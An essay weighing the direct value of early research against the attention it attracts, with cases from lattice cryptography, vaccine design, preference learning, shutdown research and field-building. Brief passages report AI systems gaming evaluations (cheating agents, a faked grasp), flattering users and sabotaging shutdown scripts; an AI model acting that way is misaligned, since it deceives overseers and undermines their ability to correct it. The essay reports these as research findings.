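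On 30 November 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said the method poses no practical danger, but it is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run (Free Press Journal, *AI Fear*). Peikert said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards, and that lattice schemes without the added structure now looked more secure. Regev's bulky original may therefore have held up better than the faster version.

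Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for America's most sensitive systems, urged their operators to adopt the new standards faster. It said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but it didn't say which. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks smaller elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives a more cautious reading, because earlier NSA guidance had already favoured the alternatives listed in the advisory. Officials say there is no immediate and widespread threat.

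If Valsorda is right, cryptographers spent 30 years preparing for quantum computers and ended up with a defence against AI. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare has suggested "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) draws a different lesson, that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. That ability is a general-purpose resource, the kind least damaged by nearsightedness about future problems.

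### The coronavirus spike protein

A coronavirus uses a spike on its surface to enter a cell, and the spike changes shape irreversibly in the process. A vaccine should contain the spike in its original shape, because the antibodies that are best at blocking infection recognise that shape. But spikes made in a laboratory tend to change to the later shape.

In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and colleagues solved a similar problem for RSV, a virus dangerous to babies. They then worked with other groups on MERS, a coronavirus that had killed several hundred people. In 2017 they reported that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with proline, which is unusually stiff, kept the spike in its original shape. Several journals had rejected the paper, so it was probably attracting little attention at that point.

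After Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, researchers put the two prolines in the matching positions within days. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. The vaccines from Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all use the change. The original goal was a MERS vaccine, and none has been licensed, but the design transferred because the two viruses have similar spikes.

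The early result was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an effective vaccine. CureVac used the same prolines with a different form of RNA, and its vaccine was only 48% effective, though new variants and a low dose may have contributed. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine worked well with an unmodified spike. McLellan's laboratory tested about 100 further changes in the first half of 2020 and found a better design with six prolines, which suggests it could have found the first two within months if it had needed to.

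So the work done before 2020 mainly saved time, but that time was extremely valuable. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.65 million a month. If half of that benefit had come a month later, roughly 800,000 more people would have died. The half and the month are made-up figures, but the harm from even a much shorter delay would have far outweighed the cost of the research.

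### Learning from human preferences

The method that Christiano helped to develop for training models on people's judgements began as safety research on games and simulated robots. Its purpose was to teach a system tasks that people can recognise but can't define, such as doing a graceful backflip. In 2017 he, Amodei and four others at OpenAI and DeepMind had a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one in each. A second model learned to give every clip a score R so that

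chance that A is preferred to B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

For example, if A's score is one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The system then practised behaviour that earned high scores, while the person kept judging new clips. About 900 judgements, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Five years later OpenAI used the same basic procedure in ChatGPT. It kept the comparisons, the learned score and the training against that score, but dropped the robots, the games and the original learning algorithm. Some companies have since replaced many of the human judges with AI models, and a 2023 method does without the separate scoring model. Through all of these changes the formula has stayed the same, and two statisticians had published it in 1952. The method worked for chatbots as well as robots because it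 requires only that someone can compare two outputs.

It is much less clear whether this training helped safety. Besides the earlier dispute over whether it sped up AI, people disagree about what it teaches models. It does make them follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, and it gave researchers a working method whose failures they could study. But it rewards what people approve of, which may not be what is true. The 2017 team had already seen a simulated hand move between the camera and an object so that the hand only seemed to be grasping it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that after this kind of training, people with limited time accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users.

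The method was meant as a step towards controlling systems whose work people can't fully check, and its flaw matters most with those systems. Companies' heavy use of the method shows that its results lasted, but not that they had direct value for the later problem.

### Safety research that later systems left unused

Other safety work from the same period assumed a kind of AI that companies didn't build. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. They assumed that the AI maximises a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. One proposal was to use one formula if nobody presses the off switch and another if somebody does, with a correction added to the second so that the AI's expected score is the same either way. The AI would then have no reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch, but it would also have no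 reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any copies it made of itself.

This proposal is of little use for a language model, which has no such formula for a designer to edit. The model's tendencies are spread across billions of numbers set during training. MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, said in 2020 that a different set of research projects it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it shifted its emphasis to policy and public communication.

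The question has remained useful longer than the proposed answer. Researchers now test whether language models resist being switched off, and in 2025 Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script in some of its tests. The 2015 paper was of direct value here because it explained what to look for and why it would matter, but that is a small benefit for years of mathematical work.

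### When direct value survives

A result seems to last when it depends on few details of the future system. Regev needed to know only what kinds of computation an attacker could do, and Christiano's group needed only outputs that people could compare. The off-switch proposal required a particular internal design. Being early was less of a problem than relying on details nobody could yet see. Regev's problem became a standard after 19 years, but within five years much of the 2015 mathematics no longer fit the systems being built.

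Early work is also hard to replace when later steps have to wait for it. In the direct-value formula p·n/r, a large total r makes each year of work less valuable because any year can replace any other. The years cryptographers spent trying to break lattice schemes weren't interchangeable, since each attack built on earlier ones. Hiring ten times as many people in 2023 would not have given NIST the same grounds for confidence.

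These attacks also make it harder to separate results from attention. Regev's problem became trustworthy because hundreds of people took it seriously enough to attack it. Without that attention, NIST would have had no good reason to choose it, however sound the mathematics. The earlier formulas add direct value to attention value, but here each had little value without the other.

These are also all famous cases, chosen partly because something came of them. Only NIST's competition has a proper list of failures, and its success rate was 5 in 69, or about 7%. Even that is too high an estimate for early research in general, because every entrant had a precise problem to solve and experts ready to test the answer.

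### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people overrate both the results of early AI safety work and the field-building around it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought founding a field to study such problems back then would have been as silly as trying to solve them. In his view, people should build a field shortly before they need it.

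One of his reasons is that people find most useful safeguards by examining concrete designs. Engineers can check a nuclear plant's plans pipe by pipe and ask what happens if each one bursts, but they can't do this with an abstract idea of a power station. He also argued in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022) that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. Until then, he would have between 10 and 100 people think about the possible problems, and perhaps set up a system for tracking progress so that everyone else knows when to start.

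Hanson thinks drawing more attention than this does harm. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonies for 50 years, and people have learned to ignore them. If the public hears for decades that dangerous AI is coming, it may not listen when the danger is real. He makes an exception for a scenario where one AI system suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful, since there would be no later chance to act. But he considers this unlikely, because innovation in most fields consists of many small steps.

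His point about investment means that early work must attract more later work than the comparison with direct value required. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar grows to $2.65 over 20 years, so a funder who waits can buy 2.65 years of fully relevant work instead of one year now. If the early year has a relevance of 0.3, its results are worth 0.3 years of fully relevant work, about a ninth as much. To match saving, it must also attract 2.35 years of useful work. The rough estimate was that the first 200 researcher-years of AI safety attracted 3.5 to 35 later years for each early one, including work that missed the problem. At the low end of that range, early work did better than saving only if more than about two-thirds of the work it attracted addressed the problem.

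This calculation assumes that good researchers can be hired when the problem arrives, without a rise in their pay. Both are doubtful if nobody has trained such people. Waiting can also do harm, as with quantum-resistant cryptography. The obvious warning sign would be a quantum computer that can break current encryption, and by then spies would already have copied messages to decrypt with it.

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast looks much worse now that the expert panel that puts AGI at 2050 is among the more cautious forecasters and AI agents have broken into real companies. By his own rule, many of the problems are now concrete enough to work on. But a wrong date doesn't refute his view about how people solve problems. The 2017 method grew out of experiments on real systems and the spike design came from a real virus, whereas the off-switch mathematics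 was about an AI that existed only on paper. Shor's machine also existed only on paper, but its design was exact enough to work with.

### Questions that can wait

A 2026 essay, *Which questions can't we punt?*, gives similar advice based on nearly the opposite forecast. Cotton-Barratt, who made the claim about attention 11 years earlier, co-wrote it. The essay covers AI strategy, or research on what governments, companies and others should do as AI advances. A question is puntable if people can leave it to later researchers, or to later AI systems, without losing much.

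The essay argues that strategy researchers now have more questions than they can handle, but that AI systems and wider human attention will eventually add far more capacity for this work. It guesses that capacity will reach a hundred times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Under logarithmic returns, a hundredfold increase in the total work done makes an extra year of work worth a hundredth as much. So researchers should assume that a late-stage question can wait unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. Such questions include how to divide up galaxies and what laws should govern life alongside superintelligent agents. Researchers do need to work now on how existing checks and balances will cope with the first powerful systems, and on what to automate first.

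The essay makes several exceptions. Researchers should still do a quick first analysis of a question that can be left for later, in case they are wrong about the timing. They should also start early on new concepts that may take a long time to develop. Building coalitions can be urgent too, because support for an idea may last well into the period of advanced AI, and people may be slow to take strategic advice from machines. This last exception implies that the attention early work attracts can stay useful for longer than its results.

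Ord replied that the argument goes through if one is sure the later work will come, but that uncertainty about this weakens it substantially. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they do almost no more. The expected value of work now is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

of what it would be with no later work, so it falls by about half. At a 90% chance of abundant work, the result is 0.109, or roughly a tenfold cut. Ord pointed out that it isn't very rare for the best project of one kind to be more than twice as good as the best of another, and in those cases a halving is no reason to switch. He therefore considered timing an important factor in choosing what to work on, but not a filter. He thought that even 90% was hard to reach. The systems might belong to a company that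 doesn't use them for this work, they might improve at engineering before philosophy, or people might need the answer sooner than expected.

Ord also calculated how the whole field should divide its work. Under logarithmic returns, people should do half as much work on a topic with a 50% chance of abundant later help as on an equally important topic that can't wait, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%. A funder with $10 million for two such topics would therefore give the one that may get later help about $3.3 million in the first case and $0.9 million in the second. Ord warned that he had simplified by assuming either no later help or an overwhelming amount.

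Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but objected to treating it as a discount. He argued that if early work matters only in worlds where AI help fails to arrive, researchers should design it for those worlds. They should also ask whether they have more influence in those worlds and whether they could make the help arrive in time. He was unsure which worlds offered more influence. He also thought it was often reasonable to put the chance of help arriving in time above 90%. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

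Ord accepted the first point but still doubted the second. His caution there seems better founded, since plentiful research capacity doesn't ensure that anyone applies it to a given question. The Moon example shows only that the capacity can exist in time.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI makes the total amount of research a hundred times larger, early results and the attention they attract both lose about 99% of their value, because both add to that total. Their relative value stays the same. Attention becomes more valuable than results when it can influence what the AI systems work on. Suppose that one company's systems do as much research as 100,000 people, and that it devotes 2% of this to safety. Persuading it to devote 3% for a year would add 1,000 researcher-years, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading it would be worth as much as one person's research for a year. These numbers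 are invented, but they show why computing power and a company's priorities could become better targets for attention than new researchers.

The best direct evidence on automated alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that OpenAI researchers had posed in 2023, which was how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure was

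(result − weak model's level) / (strong model's full level − weak model's level)

so 0 means that the strong model learned to do no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of work on existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost $18,000.

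This overstates what the agents can do in general. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher, while another ran the code it was meant to judge and read off the answer. Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The company was also testing its own product. Newer models may do better, but they may also be better at cheating.

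The agents made such fast progress because people had already defined the problem and a way to measure success. The 2023 work is therefore another early result that stayed useful. It also suggests that trusted evaluation methods will become more valuable as research becomes cheaper. Without them, a company could buy thousands of hours of alignment research and be unable to tell which findings were real.

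Recruiting people may still matter when the score doesn't settle the question. After Claude's discovery about lattices, a newly formed group of cryptographers had to judge how serious it was. Lyubashevsky and Peikert were among the experts who explained its limits. They had worked on the structured version of Regev's problem 16 years earlier, when a dangerous quantum computer was a remote prospect. Training someone to make such judgements takes years, so a student who enters alignment research in 2027 may not be ready before 2032. That is soon enough under the expert panel's forecast, but about five years too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

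## How to choose projects that draw useful attention

A researcher planning her next year has to weigh the results she might produce against the people she might bring in, and she can compare them only in a common unit. A convenient one is a year of fully relevant work done close to the time when the problem arrives. A project's score in these years is

score = direct contribution + (work attracted × counterfactual share × on-target share) − harm

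The counterfactual share is the part of the attracted work that would not have happened without the project. A project does harm when it puts people off, uses up credibility, or speeds up dangerous AI.

Suppose she can spend the year on a narrow piece of theory, on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) published with a list of open problems, or on a popular campaign. All the inputs are invented.

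| One researcher-year spent on | Direct contribution | Work attracted | Counterfactual share | On-target share | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow theory | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Benchmark with open problems | 0.2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Popular campaign | 0 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The theory gets most of its score from its results. The benchmark's results only offset its harm, so its score comes from the 1.2 years of useful work it attracts. The campaign attracts over three times as much work as the benchmark does but comes last, because most of the newcomers would have come anyway and most of their work doesn't address the problem.

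This ranking is fragile. If the campaign's on-target share were 30% instead of 15%, its score would be 1.3 and it would rank first. It overtakes the theory at about 17% and the benchmark at about 28%, and nobody can estimate the share that precisely before a campaign starts. Errors also multiply. If each of the benchmark's three figures for attracted work could be half or double her estimate, its score of 1.2 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 9.6. The rule is therefore more useful for finding which estimate the choice depends on than for picking a project. Someone who favours the campaign should first find out what people did after similar campaigns.

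It is also easy to underestimate the harm. On the earlier estimate, the AI safety field does about 4,400 researcher-years of work a year, so bringing dangerous AI forward by one hour would lose the field about half a researcher-year of work. The example assumes the campaign does no more harm than that.

A funder could also save her money for later work. In the discussion of Hanson's views, saving paid for 2.65 years of later work, and none of the three projects matches that. With these inputs, she should save unless she doubts that she could hire good researchers later or expects the problem to arrive sooner.

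The rule is more reliable for small changes to a project, because most of the uncertain numbers stay the same. Suppose that spending five weeks on a tutorial would lead the benchmark to attract eight years of work instead of six. The gain is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 years. Five weeks at the benchmark's average rate would yield only about 0.12 years, so she should write the tutorial.

### Writing for machine-learning researchers

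The people best placed to work on AI safety are often machine-learning researchers who have never considered it. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed eight introductions to the subject to about 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

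The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. Their favourite was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Two pieces that effective altruists tend to like, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, came last. In their comments, the researchers asked for evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

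This was a small pilot study with several weaknesses. Everyone went through the material in the same order. This took about three and a half hours, so the people who agreed to take part may have been unusually patient. They could see who had written each piece, so the results don't separate the effect of an author's standing from that of the argument. A talk by Gates, who was running the study, came second. Most importantly, nobody checked whether any of the researchers later worked on safety.

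One reader of the study suggested that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on less relevant topics. Another pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. If a gentler text attracts twice as many people but halves the share who work on relevant topics, the number working on those topics stays the same.

A writer can sometimes avoid this by keeping the question and explaining it differently. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics. Hendrycks and a co-author later covered many of the same research areas for readers who cared about existential risk, and explained that many of the academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it. An academic who takes up one of these problems for ordinary reasons may do just as much good as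 someone who fears extinction. But she may also drift away sooner, because she has no reason to prefer the version of the problem that matters for the most dangerous systems.

### Questions that newcomers can take up

Gates and Burns called for more lists of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. Ajeya Cotra had proposed a line of research of this kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3's training data included so much about illness that the model might have been able to give better medical advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated those strangers. She wanted researchers to find ways to get such a model to use the information it had learned.

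One method she suggested was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a model that knows more about a subject than one group of people but less than another, for example more about medicine than patients but less than doctors. They then try to help the patients train the model to give advice as good as if doctors had trained it. They use the doctors' knowledge only to check the result. The patients stand in for humanity supervising a system that knows more than any person.

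Cotra thought this work's potential for growth was perhaps its most important advantage. Each new model would bring new tasks, so the work could absorb a constant share of all machine-learning research, perhaps 1% or 5%. A capable software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing. But she said she would not support the work purely to boost the careers of people worried about AI. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a first sandwiching experiment, which shows that others could take up the question. Not all of this follow-up is evidence for her view, because a reader from OpenAI replied to her essay that his team was already doing similar work.

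Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas out of ten for how much they help prevent extreme risks and how neglected they are. Four of the areas show how he reasoned:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
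| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness scored badly because companies need it to sell products and would pay for the research anyway, so its counterfactual share under the scoring rule is low. They would also use it to put AI into service faster, which counts as some harm. The scores are Critch's own opinion, and he said he gave almost no weight to what other researchers thought.

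He favoured areas like accountability because he expected the public to make demands of AI companies over the following 10 to 30 years, and thought researchers could make those demands easier for governments to enforce by showing in advance that companies can meet them. A company can more easily claim that regulators are asking for the impossible when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists.

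Linking a project to an established field brings in people who already have jobs and skills, but it can also draw the project away from its goal. In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability. A company can therefore appear to make its systems safer just by making them more capable. Benchmark designers can check for this before release by testing models of different sizes and seeing whether general ability predicts the scores.

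A respected author helps, but isn't always enough. Critch recommended a 2018 paper about robust AI and robust human organisations by Thomas Dietterich, an eminent machine-learning researcher. Two years later it had eight citations.

### Demonstrations, timing and openings

A demonstration can persuade people who would never read an argument, as the cultured meat burger did with investors. With AI, it can also advertise what the technology can do. Cotra thought exciting demonstrations were much more likely than written arguments to encourage investment in larger models, which made her somewhat less enthusiastic about her own proposal. Showing a failure in a model the public already uses carries less of this risk than revealing a new ability.

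Timing matters most for work meant for officials. If policy windows open at random about once every eight years, as in the asteroid example, there is a 39% chance that at least one opens during a four-year project. A researcher who writes a short, usable version in the first year will have something to offer if one does.

Newcomers also need jobs in the field. In 2021 Cotra saw the small number of organisations offering suitable ones as a big bottleneck. Late in 2025 MATS Research, which runs the research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that hiring had become so selective that promising candidates couldn't enter the field, and that AI automation was raising the bar further. Its recommendations included standard evaluations by mentors and giving trainees access to the code that companies use.

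If 500 qualified people are competing for 100 jobs, a project that attracts 50 more applicants adds nobody to the field in the short run, though it may make the 100 hires slightly better. Training someone who can supervise ten new researchers might add ten. So the value of a popular essay depends on whether other people have created openings for its readers. Its author can easily overlook this because she sees only the emails from enthusiastic readers.

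### Estimates for field-building programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published models in 2023 that compare ways of bringing people into the field. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of work done now by an average machine-learning scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. A PhD student's year counts for a tenth as much as that scientist's, and a professor's for ten times as much. Work done a year later counts for 20% less. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the estimates for students, and a companion model covers events for professionals.

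| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
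| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

One scientist's year counts as 84 because the modellers assumed she is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one.

The figure for the social event is hard to believe. A reader who went through the code found that the modellers had assumed about 312 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. That implies each attendee does about half a year of extra research because of the event. The modellers also assumed that attendees' later research would become very slightly more relevant and that the effect would last for years. The figure is enormous because they multiplied this tiny effect, which nobody had measured, by hundreds of people and divided by a tiny budget.

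The modellers warned that most of their inputs were first guesses, and that switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a result more than a thousandfold. The model is more informative about the relative effects of design changes. It estimates that a prize for research on stopping AI from seeking power would produce 490 years of research, compared with 26 for the original prize on detecting hidden backdoors in models, even though it costs $15,000 less. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the new topic is ten times as relevant. The workshop's organisers also tried to improve relevance by giving awards to papers that analysed existential risk in an appendix.

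The 20% discount also bears on the 2015 claim. The modellers justified the discount by arguing that if researchers had started work on mechanistic interpretability a year earlier, the field might now be 20% larger. This is Cotton-Barratt's growth model in another form, so citing these results as evidence for attention value is circular. At a 20% discount, a year of research now is worth six years in eight years' time, when today's older undergraduates might be finishing a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will understand the systems better, a year now is worth only 0.23 of a year then. This second view deserves more weight for a later problem, and it makes programmes for students look better compared with events for professionals.

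### When attention becomes the goal

Attention is much easier to count than useful work. A researcher can look up her citations at any time, but she may need ten years to learn whether the people who cited her made any progress. If funders reward attention because they can count it, they will get more of it. In the invented example, a funder who looked only at the amount of work attracted would choose the campaign, even though it has the lowest score.

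Citation counts are a poor guide even to whether a result is true. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. One explanation they offered is that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results.

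Headlines have a similar problem. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health research from British universities and found that 40% contained more direct advice than the research paper did. A third of the releases on correlations contained stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper. When a release was exaggerated, the news stories usually were too. But there was little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities may have damaged their credibility without gaining any extra attention.

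Suppose exaggeration does work, and raises the useful work that the benchmark attracts from 1.2 years to 1.8. If its author plans five more projects like it, and exposure would halve the work each attracts from 1.2 years to 0.6, she would lose three years of work in total. On average, exaggerating then loses more work than it gains if the chance of exposure exceeds 20%. When the problem is decades away, there is plenty of time for someone to discover the exaggeration. This calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else in a small field, whom outsiders may stop believing too.

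Exaggeration also affects who joins the field. One reader of Gates and Burns's study was terrified of convincing people with arguments that don't track the truth, because people recruited that way would probably be bad at alignment research. Critch had another reason to avoid exaggeration, which is that if researchers overstate how complete their solutions are, officials can no longer treat a solution's existence as a sign that a demand is reasonable.

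### Research done for its own sake

A good researcher might dislike choosing projects for the attention they attract. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project suggested instead working on something that looks important, trying to do it well and seeing who joins. A stronger objection is that good research attracts people only when the researcher isn't trying to attract them. On this view, someone who wants an audience will avoid slow problems, stop when the result is impressive enough and lose the respect of the people she most wants to reach. Shor's algorithm and Seeman's techniques brought many people into their fields, and it is hard to imagine a funder getting either by asking for work that would attract attention.

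This is largely true of choosing the question, and the scoring rule gives a reason why. Newcomers tend to work on the question in the paper that interested them, so their work is likely to help if the author chose that question because solving it would help. If she chose it because it was fashionable, the on-target share will be low however many people come. So even someone who cares only about attention value has a reason to choose questions for their importance.

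The objection is much weaker for work done after the research is finished. Releasing the code, listing what remains unsolved and explaining the result to researchers in a neighbouring field don't make the result any worse. These tasks take time, and some excellent researchers are bad at them, but a colleague can do them. A funder could let the researcher choose the question and pay someone else to write a tutorial.

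### Counting the people who stay

Nobody seems to know how many researchers fellowships add to the field, though they should be among the easiest projects to evaluate because organisers know every participant's name. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay assembled a dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. He left open how many still worked on safety after one, two or three years, and he called the proportion who would have entered the field anyway the "Golden Egg". According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody appears to have taken up that question since. The same piece found that an organisation's figures for how many fellows get jobs can differ between its own web pages.

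Most of the evidence comes from asking former fellows. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a late-2025 survey with 123 respondents, and warns that those who chose to answer were mostly engaged and successful. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is compatible with almost any effect.

In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people entered the field because of the camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. They surveyed and tracked participants, and concluded that 5 to 10% plausibly became safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. That would be very cheap, but the estimate may be biased because the camp's organisers commissioned the study and Yagudin had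 attended the camp.

A better method would be to copy Howell's study of energy grants and compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose that after three years, 40% of those who barely got in are working on the problem, compared with 25% of those who barely missed out. The fellowship then accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points, a counterfactual share of about 38%. An evaluator would need roughly 150 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, and only some are near the cut-off, so she would have to combine several cohorts. This became more practical in summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally instead of letting each research stream select its own fellows. Rejected applicants may join another fellowship, so the comparison would show what one programme adds while the others exist.

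She could estimate the on-target share by giving a sample of each person's later work to reviewers who don't know which group the person was in. For a paper or benchmark, she could contact a random sample of the people who used it and ask what they would have worked on instead. The follow-up should last at least five years, since grants can change what scientists do for that long without having a permanent effect.

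These measures can be gamed too. If a fellowship admits only people who were already committed to AI safety, nearly all of them will stay in the field, but few will have needed the fellowship. Funders should therefore ask for both the share of fellows who stay and the share who would not be there without the fellowship.

### The welfare of AI systems

AI welfare is a good test of the rule because people disagree about whether AI systems with morally important experiences or interests are decades away or already exist. In November 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors, including the philosopher David Chalmers, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, but didn't claim that any already are. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems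 for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

Anthropic has since done some of this. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. Longview Philanthropy and two other funders also invited applications in 2025 for research and career grants on digital sentience.

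The report shouldn't get all the credit for this. Anthropic had supported an early project on which the report was based, and had hired one of the report's authors, Kyle Fish, to work on model welfare before it came out. The same people's interest probably explains both the report and much of what Anthropic did. Not all other companies have followed. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the study of model welfare premature and dangerous, and argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

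In his advice on which questions can wait, Cotton-Barratt would postpone much of the detailed work. He and his co-author assume that large numbers of AI systems with morally important interests won't exist in the very near term, so researchers can work out later which software environments are best for a model, or exactly how a company should respond to different statements a model makes about itself. Researchers would still study which kinds of system might matter morally and when, which early decisions would be hard to reverse, and what to do if a frightening case came up soon.

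A reader of that advice agreed about the details but thought other work on AI welfare was worth doing now, mainly to keep bad norms from becoming entrenched and perhaps to establish good ones that are easy to follow. The reader also saw value in working on the subject before it becomes popular for misleading reasons. Bad norms may already be taking hold, and the subject may already be getting popular for misleading reasons. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that 67% of a sample of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. Since policies tend to last once people stop paying attention to them, rules made in haste could still be in force when AI welfare is no longer a hypothetical question.

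The scoring rule can help separate these projects. With invented inputs again, a year spent on the best surroundings for today's chatbots might score 0.05 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A public campaign claiming that current models suffer might attract a lot of work and still score 0 + 15 × 0.5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.25, because it would make the subject look ridiculous if the claim proved wrong.

A set of tests for whether models' statements about themselves are accurate, published with code and open problems, might score 0.2 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.6. Researchers can already do this kind of work. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This result gives interpretability researchers a precise question to study with existing methods, though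 it doesn't show that the model is conscious.

Norms are harder to score, because their value isn't measured in researcher-years. One way to convert it is to estimate how much work it would take to establish the same norm later, once people have settled into other habits. If that would take 100 researcher-years, and a year of work now raises the chance of establishing the norm by 2 percentage points, that year is worth about 2 researcher-years of later work. But if there is a 30% chance that a norm chosen this early is wrong, and undoing it would take just as much work, the value falls to 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 researcher-years.

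That calculation favours norms that people can easily undo. A company that keeps the weights of old models can still delete them in 2040 if researchers conclude that nothing was lost by switching the models off, but deleted weights can't be recovered.
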